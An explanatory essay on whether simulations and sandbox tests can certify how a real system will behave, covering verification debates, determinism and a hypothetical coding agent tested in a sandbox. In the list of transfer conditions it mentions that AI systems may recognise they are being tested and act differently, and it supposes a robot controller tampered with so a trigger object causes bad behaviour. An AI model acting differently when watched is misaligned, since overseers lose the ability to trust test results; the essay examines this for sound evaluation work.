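# Whether a simulation can certify how the real system will behave

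## What it means for a simulation to certify a system

A computer simulation is a program that imitates how another system behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists were the first to use such programs, directly after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and many sciences and much of engineering now depend on them. Engineers use simulations partly to judge whether a system is safe. They run a vehicle, a robot or an AI system in simulated conditions, watch for failures, and treat finding none as a reason to deploy it.

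Engineers have good reasons to rely on simulation. When a machine learns by trial and error, its mistakes in simulation hurt nobody, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather than real experience, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Self-driving cars, trains and aircraft also need so much testing that nobody can expect to run every necessary test on the finished vehicle, according to *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021). But Tangri and Calliess also warn that a control policy (the rule by which a machine chooses its actions) can respect its safety limits in simulation and break them in real use. This is most dangerous when the machine has to be safe the first time it is used in the real world.

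### Models, targets and sandboxes

A model is a description, equation or program that stands in for something else, called its target. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls the target the "real-world system". NASA first drew up the standard partly in light of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Models resemble their targets only in some respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the same shape as the real car but not the same material. Even where the two are alike, inferring the target's behavior from the model's can be difficult. The water resistance of a ship has a complicated nonlinear relation to that of its 1:100 model, so modelers have to establish that relation separately rather than multiply by one hundred.

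In the narrow sense, a simulation is a program that works through a mathematical model step by step to approximate the model's behaviour. This definition fits a simulated aircraft well, but it fits a chatbot talking to a pretend customer poorly because there is no mathematical model of the customer. The philosopher Stephan Hartmann defines a simulation more loosely, as a process that imitates another process, and his definition covers both cases. A simulated deployment is a simulation in this looser sense, because a developer runs a system in imitated conditions of use to learn how it will behave in real use.

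Developers usually do this inside a sandbox, a bounded and monitored test environment meant to keep the effects of a run from getting out. The term comes from computer security, where a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may access, and AI researchers now also use it for simulators and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence. A sandbox can contain a system well without resembling the real world, or resemble it closely and still let effects escape.

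Verification means checking that the program correctly implements the model its designers specified. Validation means checking that the model represents the target well enough for a stated use, which engineers mostly do by comparing its output with measurements. The US Defense Department adds accreditation, and AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation* quotes its definition as the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accreditation applies only to the model, so a flight simulator can be accredited even if the aircraft it imitates is not certified.

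Certifying the aircraft is a different act. Singh and colleagues reserve the word "certification" for formal attestation by a third party, but a wider sense is more useful because the reasoning is the same when a company's own staff decide on a release. In this sense, certifying a system means authorizing people to rely on a stated claim about it, under stated conditions and with stated confidence.

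The last two terms, deterministic and nondeterministic, describe how many ways a system can behave. In a deterministic system, the present state and the input determine what happens next, so given inputs lead to exactly one behaviour. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) defines a nondeterministic system as one that can move to different future states from the same state and the same input. This need not involve probabilities. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), the computer scientist Edward Lee distinguishes possibility from likelihood, since a nondeterministic model may list what could happen without specifying how often.

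Whether a program is deterministic depends on what counts as an input. Lee's example is a simple program that receives data while it is running. If the time of arrival affects the result, the program is deterministic only if that time counts as an input. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, concludes that determinism is a property of models and never of physical systems, and he has made the same argument about safety. Language models, as companies usually run them, choose each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions.

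### Three claims of different strength

Suppose a company has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by calling tools to open files, run commands and query databases. In a sandbox, the agent completes 10,000 tasks of about 100 tool calls each and never deletes a user's data. The company now wants to release it for a million tasks, which would involve about a hundred million tool calls, compared with about a million in testing.

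The company could announce that the agent will not delete users' data. This claim covers every task the agent will ever face, so a single deletion would refute it. Trial runs alone cannot establish the claim, however many there are, because they only sample what the system can do. Establishing the claim requires a proof that covers all possible behaviours.

Proofs that a system will not fail exist for some robots, and *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) shows what one requires. The method starts from an approximate model of the robot and a limited set of observed real movements. The engineer must also declare a limit on how sharply the model's error can change from one situation to a neighbouring one (a Lipschitz bound). The method uses these to compute a tube that contains every state the robot might pass through, and it certifies a planned movement only if the whole tube stays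 clear of obstacles. The certificate holds if the declared limit holds, and incorrect limits led to failures in the experiments. It is hard to see what the corresponding limit would be for a coding agent whose surroundings consist of people and their files.

A more modest claim would be that the agent deletes data at a rate below some figure *p*, with confidence *c*. Suppose *p* is one task in 1,000 and *c* is 95 per cent. Confidence of 95 per cent means that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a test of this size would produce at least one deletion at least 95 per cent of the time. The claim is still compatible with failures, since a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean close to a thousand deletions over the million tasks.

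A certificate from a simulation is initially a claim about the simulation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on the safety of learned simulators, calls for repeated exposure and reported uncertainty rather than a single successful demonstration wherever failures are rare and serious. But it also warns that ordinary simulation misses rare physical events and the way people respond. Running the same simulation more times will not add them. Tangri and Calliess avoid this problem by not relying on the simulator for safety. Their method offers a probabilistic guarantee for learned control policies that does not depend on the quality of the simulation. A poor simulation only makes the method use real-world data less efficiently.

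The company's weakest claim would be that the 10,000 clean tasks are one piece of evidence among several. Such evidence usually goes into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) gives an example in which a small drone's simulated mission, completed in a 23 mph wind, can support the claim that the drone navigates safely in extreme winds. But 23 mph is only a fresh breeze on the Beaufort scale, and the example covers a single mission, so most of the support for the claim has to come from other evidence. The coding company would likewise have to present its clean record alongside safeguards such as backups and restricted permissions.

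"Certified by simulation" can mean any of the three claims. A statement that the agent passed 10,000 tests may support only the weakest claim but lead a listener to believe the strongest. Singh and colleagues call this over-claiming and count it as one of two recurring failures in the use of sandbox evidence. The other is an attack on the test apparatus or its records.

### Simulating a system and simulating its surroundings

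Every test involves a system and the surroundings it operates in, and a developer can simulate either or both. Aeronautical engineers who use differential equations to predict how an aircraft responds to its control surfaces are simulating the aircraft. If they also calculate the gusts it meets, they are simulating the surroundings too. In the coding example, the agent is real and everything around it is simulated, including the users, their requests, the files and the databases.

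Robots often fall in between. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm whose learned controller passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on real hardware. The controller could be the same in both places, but the simulated gripper may have yielded in an idealised way, or the simulated clock may have lacked the small delays of a real one. Or someone may have tampered with the controller so that a particular object triggers bad behaviour, and no test included that object. Detecting each of these faults requires a different experiment.

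Tests of language models mostly imitate only the model's surroundings. The model is software, so its developer can copy the file of numbers that training produced and run the same program in the test as in the release, which nobody can do with an aircraft. Nor does anyone have practical equations that would predict the program's answers without running it. The surroundings have to be imitated because real customers, live accounts and other people's unfinished work cannot be copied, and using the originals would amount to deploying the model, with the harm the test was meant to avoid.

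So developers build substitutes. WebArena, a test environment that Singh and colleagues discuss, gives an agent self-hosted web applications to work in, and ToolSandbox gives it tools whose state changes as it uses them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which tests language models before release, is another such substitute.

The main doubt is then about the substitutes, whereas with an aircraft simulation it is about whether the equations describe the aircraft. For the coding agent, we need to know whether the simulated users give instructions as vague as real users do, whether the simulated repositories contain the only copy of anything, and whether a mistaken command has the same consequences as on a customer's machine.

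### The inference and its hidden premise

Set out in full, the reasoning from a clean test to a safe release has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The system did not fail in the simulation.
2. What the simulation showed also holds of the target.
3. Therefore the system will not fail in use.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and a version of the argument about failure rates has the same form. The second premise, the transfer assumption, usually goes unstated and is where nearly all the difficulty lies. Laboratory experiments need such an assumption too, since they also study one thing to learn about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on simulation holds that, in both cases, it takes "an argument of some substance" to show that what is learned about the first thing applies to the second.

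The first premise can also be false. Singh and colleagues note that success at a task can hide unauthorised effects on files, credentials or memory. Ten thousand completed tasks can be counted as free of deletions only if the users' data were compared before and after.

The transfer assumption itself contains five conditions.

1. Same system. The agent in use must be the agent that the company tested, including its instructions, tools and permissions. An agent that could not reach a customer database in the sandbox never had the chance to delete one.
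2. Faithful surroundings. The imitated users, tools and data must respond as the real ones would, a property known as environment fidelity. The likeness has to hold only where it bears on the failure: a pretend website can have the wrong colours, but a delete command must do what it does in the world.
3. Enough runs. The tests must be numerous and varied enough for a failure to show itself. An agent that deletes data once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a deletion, and would then cause about ten in a million.
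4. No reaction to being tested. The system must not act differently because it is in a test. AI systems can sometimes recognise one, which researchers call evaluation awareness, whether or not the system mentions it or acts on it.
5. No later change. The system, its users and its tools must stay as they were in every way that matters. A software update can end this condition overnight.

A simulation could fail the second condition and still support the conclusion if it were harsher than the real world in every respect that leads to deletions, but few developers could show this for a sandbox full of simulated people.

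Engineers have drawn up similar lists. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), whose case studies include an underwater vehicle, treats simulation as arguably necessary, provided that its fidelity can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing validates it. Singh and colleagues name six assumptions behind using sandbox results to support a claim about deployment: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Neither list has a separate entry for a system that reacts to being tested. The omission is understandable in work on vehicles, since an underwater vehicle cannot recognize a simulation, but it is serious for language models, which may be able to.

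Singh and colleagues also propose a rule for combining the supports of a claim. A reviewer grades each necessary support as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim gets the lowest of these grades. They apply the rule to a case close to the invented one, in which an agent does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox and someone infers that it is safe to use on real accounts. Even if the test records are excellent, there is no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent on a real account, so the claim is graded "absent". The tests support only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox. The grades are Singh and colleagues' judgements about a hypothetical set-up, and the rule doesn't give a probability of safety. The rule can still help identify wasted effort, since the coding company's grade for real accounts would stay the same if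 it ran 100,000 sandboxed tasks instead of 10,000.

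## Whether a result about a model is a result about the system

Several writers in computer engineering, philosophy and the earth sciences have argued that nobody can prove the transfer assumption, the premise that what a simulation showed is also true of the real system. Most of them wrote decades before anyone ran a language model in a sandbox. If they are right without qualification, no simulation can certify a machine. Engineers, who rely on models every day and mostly with good results, have answers to this argument.

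### The case against

If an electrical engineer describes a circuit with a differential equation and shows that the solutions settle down, she has strictly shown only that the equation is stable, even if she announces that "the system is stable". In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee writes that any definitive statement about whether a system is stable, reliable or safe is arguably a statement about a model of that system. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, from whom he learned it.

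The principle's scope depends on the meaning of "definitive". An engineer who reports that a circuit ran for a year without a fault is making a statement about the circuit. The principle applies to claims that go beyond the record, such as the claim that the circuit will never fail under a permitted load. To reach that conclusion, she needs a description of the circuit that implies it, and the conclusion is only as good as the fit between the description and the circuit. Lee still accepts inferences from a model to a real system when the model is faithful to the system, though he adds that fidelity is always approximate.

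The philosopher James Fetzer had earlier drawn a harsher conclusion about program verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, called programming an exact science, in which deduction alone could in principle reveal every consequence of running a program from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport 2012) collects this and similar statements by Hoare. Fetzer (1988) replied in *Program Verification* that the idea depends on an ambiguity. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, and we know only from experience whether the hardware behaves as it should. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

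Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the broadest attack in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, where they argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Many of their examples come from groundwater studies, which governments use to judge whether buried nuclear waste will stay where it is. The US Department of Energy, in its assessment of a proposed waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and her co-authors think nobody could determine this.

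One of their reasons is that natural systems are never closed. They call a system closed if its description includes everything that could affect the outcome, as the rules of arithmetic do. Their example of an incomplete description is a promise to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere, but it didn't allow for that. A groundwater model is always incomplete too, because modellers measure the rock in only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, and have to estimate the rest. Drilling holes everywhere wouldn't solve this, since the holes might change the flow of water that the modellers wanted to predict.

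Another reason is that more than one model can fit the same measurements. Two wrong assumptions may even cancel each other out, so that a faulty model gives the right numbers, and often nobody can tell that this has happened. A modeller who treats a good fit as proof therefore commits a fallacy that logicians call affirming the consequent. It has this form:

1. If P is true, then Q is true.
2. Q is true.
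3. Therefore P is true.

A correct model would match the data, but an incorrect one might too, so a match does not prove that the model is correct. Suppose a writer stays at home whenever it rains. Finding her at home does not prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a sunny day to work on a paper she cares about. The company with the coding agent would make the same mistake if it argued that its agent is safe because a safe agent would pass the sandbox tests and its agent passed them.

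A mismatch is more informative because it shows that something is wrong, but it may not show what. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, recalls the astronomers who looked for the apparent shift in the stars' positions that Copernicus's theory implied. They found none, and many rejected the theory, but their mistake was to assume that the stars were near enough for the shift to be visible. When an agent fails in a sandbox, the fault may likewise lie in the agent or in the sandbox. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, describes a similar problem in physics, where a wrong result may come from a coding error or from the model itself. He recommends leaving a verified model unchanged while comparing it with the world, and simulating the same target with at least two different models.

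The charge of affirming the consequent is correct, but it applies to all empirical knowledge. Oreskes and colleagues accept this, and conclude that we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. So the fallacy alone gives us no reason to trust a groundwater model less than a calculation about a bridge. For that we need to know how well such models have predicted. A footnote to their article cites a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked a model's past forecasts, and none of the five models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases the modellers had tuned the model to a short run of data that did not cover the conditions the site could experience. Five studies of one kind of model are a small sample, but they give better grounds for distrust than the fallacy does.

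### The replies to Fetzer

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man in his article. They said that researchers in the field did not claim that a proof gives an absolute guarantee of what hardware will do. Fetzer answered that Hoare had claimed it. He also denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

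Hoare's words partly support both sides. He looked forward to "mathematical certainty" about a program, its compiler and the hardware of the computer. But in the same sentence, which Rapaport quotes, he said that the reliability of the electronics would limit the resulting confidence. This leaves open the gap between proof and machine that Fetzer insisted on.

In a calmer reply, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) treats program verification as applied mathematics, with the same limits as the rest of applied mathematics. A proof about a mathematical model of a computer shows that the machine will behave in a certain way if the model fits it. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but there can be good evidence that it does. The Fallacy of Identification is Barwise's name for forgetting this condition and treating the model as the thing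 itself.

He also thought the evidence for the "if" part was unusually good for computers, since people build them and know how they work. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young, who also criticized Fetzer, followed the description down to individual logic gates and found the remaining gap too small to matter. Dobson and Randell conceded more, holding that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, and that a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

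Taken literally, Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible also has a very short refutation. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, notes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification could be one that is true whatever happens. Every program meets such a specification, and the proof takes one step. But that proof would give people on an aircraft no assurance about how its software will behave.

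By 1990 little disagreement in principle remained. In an online exchange (Fetzer and Martin 1990), Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining question was how far a real machine, in its real surroundings, departs from the model used in the proof.

Barwise thought the computer itself usually departed little from its model. He was much more worried about its surroundings. Many "bugs", he observed, occur because nobody anticipated some situation in which the program would have to operate, or some use that people would make of it, and not because of programming errors. To foresee these situations and uses, a designer may need to model what a user believes about the program, what she wants, and whether she can handle a mouse quickly. Barwise considered this much harder than modelling the computer or the solar system, which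 he called "a piece of cake" by comparison.

*The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft memo by the computer scientist John McCarthy, draws the line between a program and its surroundings more exactly. His example is a program that helps control landings at an airport. One specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and internal records. It might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after receiving a report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft not using the system. McCarthy likens the difference between the two specifications to the difference between ordering someone to do something and getting him to do it.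 He allows that a proof could also cover safe landings, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

For the coding agent, "the agent never sends a delete command" is a specification of the first kind, and "no user loses data" is one of the second. The agent could meet the first specification and still violate the second by overwriting a user's file.

Hoare originally wrote that the consequences of running a program follow from its text "in any given environment". Barwise left those words out when he quoted the claim, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to correct him. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the description, the consequences can be proved, but the proof is only as useful as the description is accurate.

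### Building the machine to match the model

Lee's reply to the sceptics starts from a difference between science and engineering. A scientist's model has to match its target. When a groundwater forecast is wrong, the hydrologist must change the model, because she cannot change the aquifer. In engineering, the model is often a specification written first, and the builder must make the product match it. If a chip does not compute what its design requires, the manufacturer can throw away the chip.

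The digital chip is Lee's best example because its physics is untidy. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, the crystal has defects, and no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. The design leaves all of this out and describes zeros and ones that change in regular steps, with exactly one result for any given inputs. Designers make the silicon match this description by counting a range of low voltages as zero and a separate range of high voltages as one, so that small fluctuations don't change the result. A common clock sets when the circuit records its intermediate results, so small variations in speed don't matter either. Engineers routinely design circuits that perform the same function billions of times a second for years without a mistake, and Lee considers this fidelity unprecedented in human history.

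This answers part of the case against. A chip's makers can use packaging, cooling and a steady power supply to protect it from much of what their model leaves out, even though a chip is no more a closed system than an aquifer is. They also know the right output for each input, so they can test whether a chip matches the design closely enough to ship. The Kopetz principle still holds, because the theorem is proved only for the design, but engineers can work on the chip until the theorem is very nearly true of it as well.

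An engineer cannot make a physical system match its model perfectly. A chip can overheat, lose power or crack, and a stray alpha particle can flip a bit in its memory. Mechanical systems depart from their equations all the time. Engineers allow for this with safety margins. Lee's example is a feedback controller, a device that keeps measuring a machine and correcting it, as a thermostat does. He says the engineer must prove that the mathematical model of the controller is stable, and that it stays stable when the numbers in the model vary within reasonable limits. If the real friction and weight fall within those limits, the result holds even though the numbers in the model were slightly wrong. Engineers can therefore rely on a model they know is inaccurate, as long as they know roughly how inaccurate it is.

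Margins work because small errors in the description usually lead to small errors in the conclusion. Barwise says that approximate assumptions give approximately correct results if the world is "continuous enough". Lee has shown that it is not always continuous enough, even for colliding billiard balls.

### Judging a model by its use

The engineer's reply does not help the hydrologist, who cannot change the rock. The philosopher Wendy Parker has defended an approach that does help, which she calls adequacy for purpose. It asks whether a model is good enough for a particular use, rather than whether it is true. A groundwater model might be adequate for siting a well next year but inadequate for predicting where buried waste will be in ten thousand years. When such a model passes a test, the result supports only the claim that it is adequate for the use in question. The Defense Department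 follows the same idea when it accredits models for specific purposes, as do the credibility standards that engineers apply to simulations.

Before Oreskes and colleagues wrote, a team of waste-site modellers at Sandia National Laboratories had asked only that a model be "adequate" for a "given purpose", in this case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this does not help unless the regulations are themselves adequate. They also quote the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who had noted that a performance standard might demand more accuracy than the data could ever support. He thought that one then has to change the standard to something more plausible that is still acceptable for the problem. Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is plausible and acceptable.

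Oreskes and colleagues also disagree with the Sandia team about testing. The team considered it a waste of resources to test a model in areas that had no bearing on compliance, but Oreskes and colleagues want tests in a wide variety of circumstances, including some that look quite unlike those expected at the site. They seem right about this even by the standard of adequacy for purpose. A model that has matched the data only under familiar conditions may have done so through errors that cancel out, and unfamiliar conditions are most likely to expose those errors.

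The two sides are otherwise closer than their language suggests. Oreskes and colleagues do not want governments to stop using models. They recommend grading a model's performance with words such as "good", "fair" and "poor", and they hold modellers responsible for showing the degree and limits of a model's correspondence to the world. The hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet wrote in 1992 that they did not want certainty and would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues call this commendably honest, and expect the public to react to it very differently than to the word "verified". They object mainly to claims that omit the degree of confidence, so most of their criticism does not apply to a certificate that states its claim, conditions and confidence, though someone still has to justify the confidence.

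### Which replies reach trained AI systems

None of these writers was discussing language models. Oreskes and colleagues mention artificial intelligence in only one sentence, where they suggest, without a separate argument, that many of its models cannot be verified either. What follows extends their arguments, and those of Lee, Barwise and McCarthy, to language models.

Lee's reply covers the chips on which a language model runs and the ordinary code that multiplies the model's stored numbers. Someone could in principle prove that code correct in the way Barwise describes, but the proof would show only that the computer produces whatever output the numbers determine. A training procedure adjusted those numbers until the outputs scored well, and nobody chose them to meet a specification of safe behaviour. The developer may have written a document about how the system should behave and trained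 the system to follow it. But a chip's design specifies the right output for every possible input, and an instruction such as "do not destroy users' work" does not do this for every possible request. The developer therefore has no complete list of correct answers against which to check the system.

In his answer to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer mentioned a similar case, cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. He argued that one could verify such programs only as the missile constructed them. The developer of a language model has an easier task in one respect, because training ends before release and leaves a finished program that can be run any number of times.

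Safety margins are hard to transfer too. A margin needs something measurable, such as the load on a beam, and some assurance that small differences have small effects. For a coding agent, removing one word changes "clear out the old test files" to "clear out the old files", and that could decide whether a customer's records are deleted. The developer can try thousands of rewordings, but unlike the proof about the controller, this sets no limit on what could happen in the nearby cases left untried.

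The engineering reply does apply to the equipment around the agent. A filter that blocks any delete command outside one folder is ordinary software, and its designer can specify exactly what it must do. The company can also make the real surroundings more like the simulated ones, which no hydrologist can do. If the agent had no access to live databases in the sandbox, the company can withhold that access in use, and if the sandbox kept a copy of every file, the company can keep copies for its customers. Each step reduces what the simulation has to get right, but none makes the customers predictable, and Barwise's doubts about modelling users still apply in full.

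Simulated users have to match people who already exist, which makes them models in the scientist's sense, so the arguments of Oreskes and colleagues apply to them. Suppose two agents each complete the 10,000 sandboxed tasks without deleting anything of value. One checks for a backup before it removes a file. The other doesn't, but none of the tasks gave it a reason to remove anything important. Their records are identical, so the company cannot tell which agent it has. It would need a different test, such as tasks in which deleting the only copy of a file is the quickest way to finish.

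Errors can cancel here as well. Simulated users might give clearer instructions than real ones, which would make deletions rarer, while simulated tools might break down more often than real ones, which would make deletions more common. The overall deletion rate might then match the rate in real use. If the developer then made the simulated tools as reliable as real ones, the sandbox would be more realistic but its estimate would be less accurate.

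Oreskes calls a related difficulty the complexity paradox. Modellers add detail to make a model more realistic, but every added part raises new questions about how well it represents the world, and it becomes harder to know whether tests of the whole model are meaningful. People may trust the model more even as its predictions become less certain. A developer who adds simulated colleagues, calendars and bank accounts to a sandbox runs this risk unless someone checks each addition against its real counterpart.

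Simulated deployment has two advantages over the simulations that Oreskes and colleagues criticised: it runs the actual agent, and its predictions can be compared with reality quickly. Customers use the product within days of its release, whereas a forecast about buried waste may concern people thousands of years from now.

Adequacy for purpose is therefore the reply that applies most widely, because it requires a stated use, a standard of accuracy and a comparison with real use, but not a specification that settles every output. After release, the coding company could check whether its sandbox predicted, to within a factor of two, how often the agent asks for permission before deleting a file in an ordinary customer's project. A good result would support further predictions of that kind, but would provide little evidence about hospital databases or kinds of deletion too rare to appear in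 the comparison.

Tsang's difficulty is more serious for a company than for a hydrologist. The people who decide how accurate the sandbox must be may also want to release the agent, and they can relax the standard after seeing the results. They would be more credible if they published the standard before the tests began or let someone outside the company set it.

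## When a deterministic model misleads about a system that can behave in several ways

A deterministic simulation gives the same result every time an engineer runs it on the same inputs, which makes it easy to debug and trust. But if the real system can do several things in the same circumstances, the simulation shows only one of them, however many times the engineer repeats the run. A clean result may still hold for the real system, and a precise condition determines when it does.

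### One system, two descriptions

Whether a system is deterministic depends on what counts as an input and what counts as behaviour. Lee adds that defining behaviour means defining an observer, because observers who record different things can disagree about whether a system did the same thing twice.

In *On Determinism*, Edwards gives a general definition of determinism for computer systems. Let *s* be the designer's specification, *c* the choices left to whoever builds the system, *i* the inputs that the description counts, and *e* everything else that might affect a run. The description is deterministic if the outputs it counts always equal some fixed function *d*(*s*, *i*), whatever *c* and *e* are. The builder's choices and the surroundings can still change anything the description leaves out, such as running time or power use.

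A deterministic flight-control program can still fly an aircraft differently on two computers. Both chips calculate the same commands, but one may issue them slightly sooner, and the aircraft responds to the timing as well as to the numbers. According to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, certifying the software is therefore not enough, so manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus stockpile enough microprocessors for an aircraft's entire production run, which may last 50 years.

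The choice of observer can make just as much difference. Suppose several programs run at once and send each other messages. An observer who takes snapshots of the whole system will see many different histories, because sometimes one program gets ahead and sometimes another does. An observer who records only the sequence of messages on each channel may see the same record every time. Edwards describes a design by Gilles Kahn that guarantees the same record, in which a program that needs a message has to wait until it arrives. Lee likewise finds that the notion of a system's "state" introduces nondeterminism that a different choice of observables avoids. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), his forthcoming book goes further, arguing that nondeterminism in computing results from modelling choices and is not inevitable when a system does several things at once.

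For a safety claim, however, the observer has to record whatever could cause the harm, and the inputs have to vary as they do in use. The company with the coding agent could make it deterministic by treating the random numbers that select each piece of text as inputs and fixing them during tests. But its customers would run it with other random numbers, so the tests would have covered only one of the ways it might behave.

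### Three colliding balls

Sometimes even exact knowledge of the inputs leaves the outcome open. In one example, three balls are on a frictionless line. The middle one is at rest, and the other two hit it from opposite sides at the same instant. The collisions are perfectly elastic, so total momentum and total kinetic energy are conserved. When only two balls collide, these two laws are enough to fix both speeds afterwards. With three balls there are three unknown speeds, so many outcomes satisfy both laws.

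Broman (2017), in *Hybrid Simulation Safety*, describes a version in which the outer balls have a mass of 1 and a speed of 1, and the middle ball has a mass of 2. One possible outcome is that the outer balls bounce back and the middle one never moves. But if the left ball arrives a moment early, then by the standard collision formulas it bounces back at a speed of 1/3 and the middle ball moves right at 2/3. The middle ball then hits the right ball, sending it off at 11/9, and recoils left at 4/9, fast enough to catch the left ball and hit it again. If the right ball arrives early, the motion is mirrored. The table gives the final velocities, with leftward motion negative.

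| Case | Left ball | Middle ball | Right ball | Total momentum | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Symmetrical bounce | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Left ball hits first | −0.48 | −0.37 | 1.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Right ball hits first | −1.22 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulator's result | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 0.56 |

The last row comes from how the simulator OpenModelica handled the simultaneous collision. Broman had written one rule for each pair of balls. Both rules applied at once, each gave the middle ball a new speed, and the second overwrote the first. The middle ball moved left and passed through the left ball, which is physically impossible, but the simulator issued no warning. The order of the rules is not supposed to matter in that language, yet when Broman swapped them, the middle ball went right instead.

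Broman calls it accidental determinism when a simulator returns the same result every time even though the model leaves the outcome open. He wants simulators to detect when this happens and enter what he calls a limbo state. The simulation would then either stop with an error message or continue according to a rule the modeller had written for the purpose.

Real balls would hardly ever arrive at exactly the same time, but *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* considers what happens as the gap between their arrivals shrinks. If the left ball arrives one second early, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, each case has exactly one outcome, and the outcomes approach a limit. If the right ball arrives early instead, the outcomes approach a different limit. Lee interprets this to mean that both limits are possible when the gap is zero, so the model is nondeterministic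 at that point. In *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, Lee (2016) states the general result that any set of deterministic models rich enough to include both Newton's laws and sudden events is "incomplete", meaning that a sequence of models in the set can close in on a case that the set does not contain.

A modeller could also describe the collision in more detail, since real balls squash slightly and take time to bounce. Lee (2014), in *Constructive Models of Discrete and Continuous Physical Phenomena*, replies that this only moves the uncertainty, because the modeller then has to know how sound waves travel through the steel. A robot's designer probably cannot know that for a particular arm at every temperature and age. Treating the balls as springs gives a single answer, but the system is then chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting positions can completely change the motion.

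The practical point doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, though Lee also appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An engineer who can measure positions only to the nearest millimetre cannot tell which ball will hit first when the difference is less than a millimetre. Depending on the order, the right ball leaves at 1.22 or 0.48. The ambiguity therefore affects a range of real cases, and a simulation that starts from the measured positions will give only one answer for each.

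The order of events causes the same trouble in software. Edwards gives the example of a C command that sets a variable to both 1 and 2 without specifying which comes first. The compiler, which translates the program for the machine, can choose either order, so a programmer who tests with only one compiler may never see the other result. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a more serious case, the investigation of possible unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The cars' software let several concurrent tasks read and change shared data without protection, so the same inputs could lead to more behaviours than anyone could test. Investigators found no conclusive evidence that the software had caused any unintended acceleration, but they severely criticised its design.

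A sandbox can hide some of the ways the real system can behave. Suppose a backup job starts just as the coding agent begins to delete old files. If the sandbox always finishes the backup first, no test will lose data. On a customer's busy server, the agent may sometimes delete files before the backup job has copied them.

### When safety carries over from the model to the target

Engineers can allow for several possible behaviours by using reachable sets. A system's reachable set at a given moment contains every output it could have at that moment, given its starting point, its planned inputs and all the uncertainties the engineer allows for. For a vehicle, this might be every position it could be in after one second. The unsafe set contains the outputs that must never occur, such as positions inside a wall. The system is safe over a period if its reachable set never overlaps the unsafe set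 during that period.

Nobody can calculate the reachable set of a real machine directly, so the engineer calculates the model's and hopes that the answer carries over. It does if the model is reachset-conformant, which means that at every time step *k*, and for every test case,

reachable set of the target at *k* ⊆ reachable set of the model at *k*.

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) reports, based on an earlier theorem, that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to its target.

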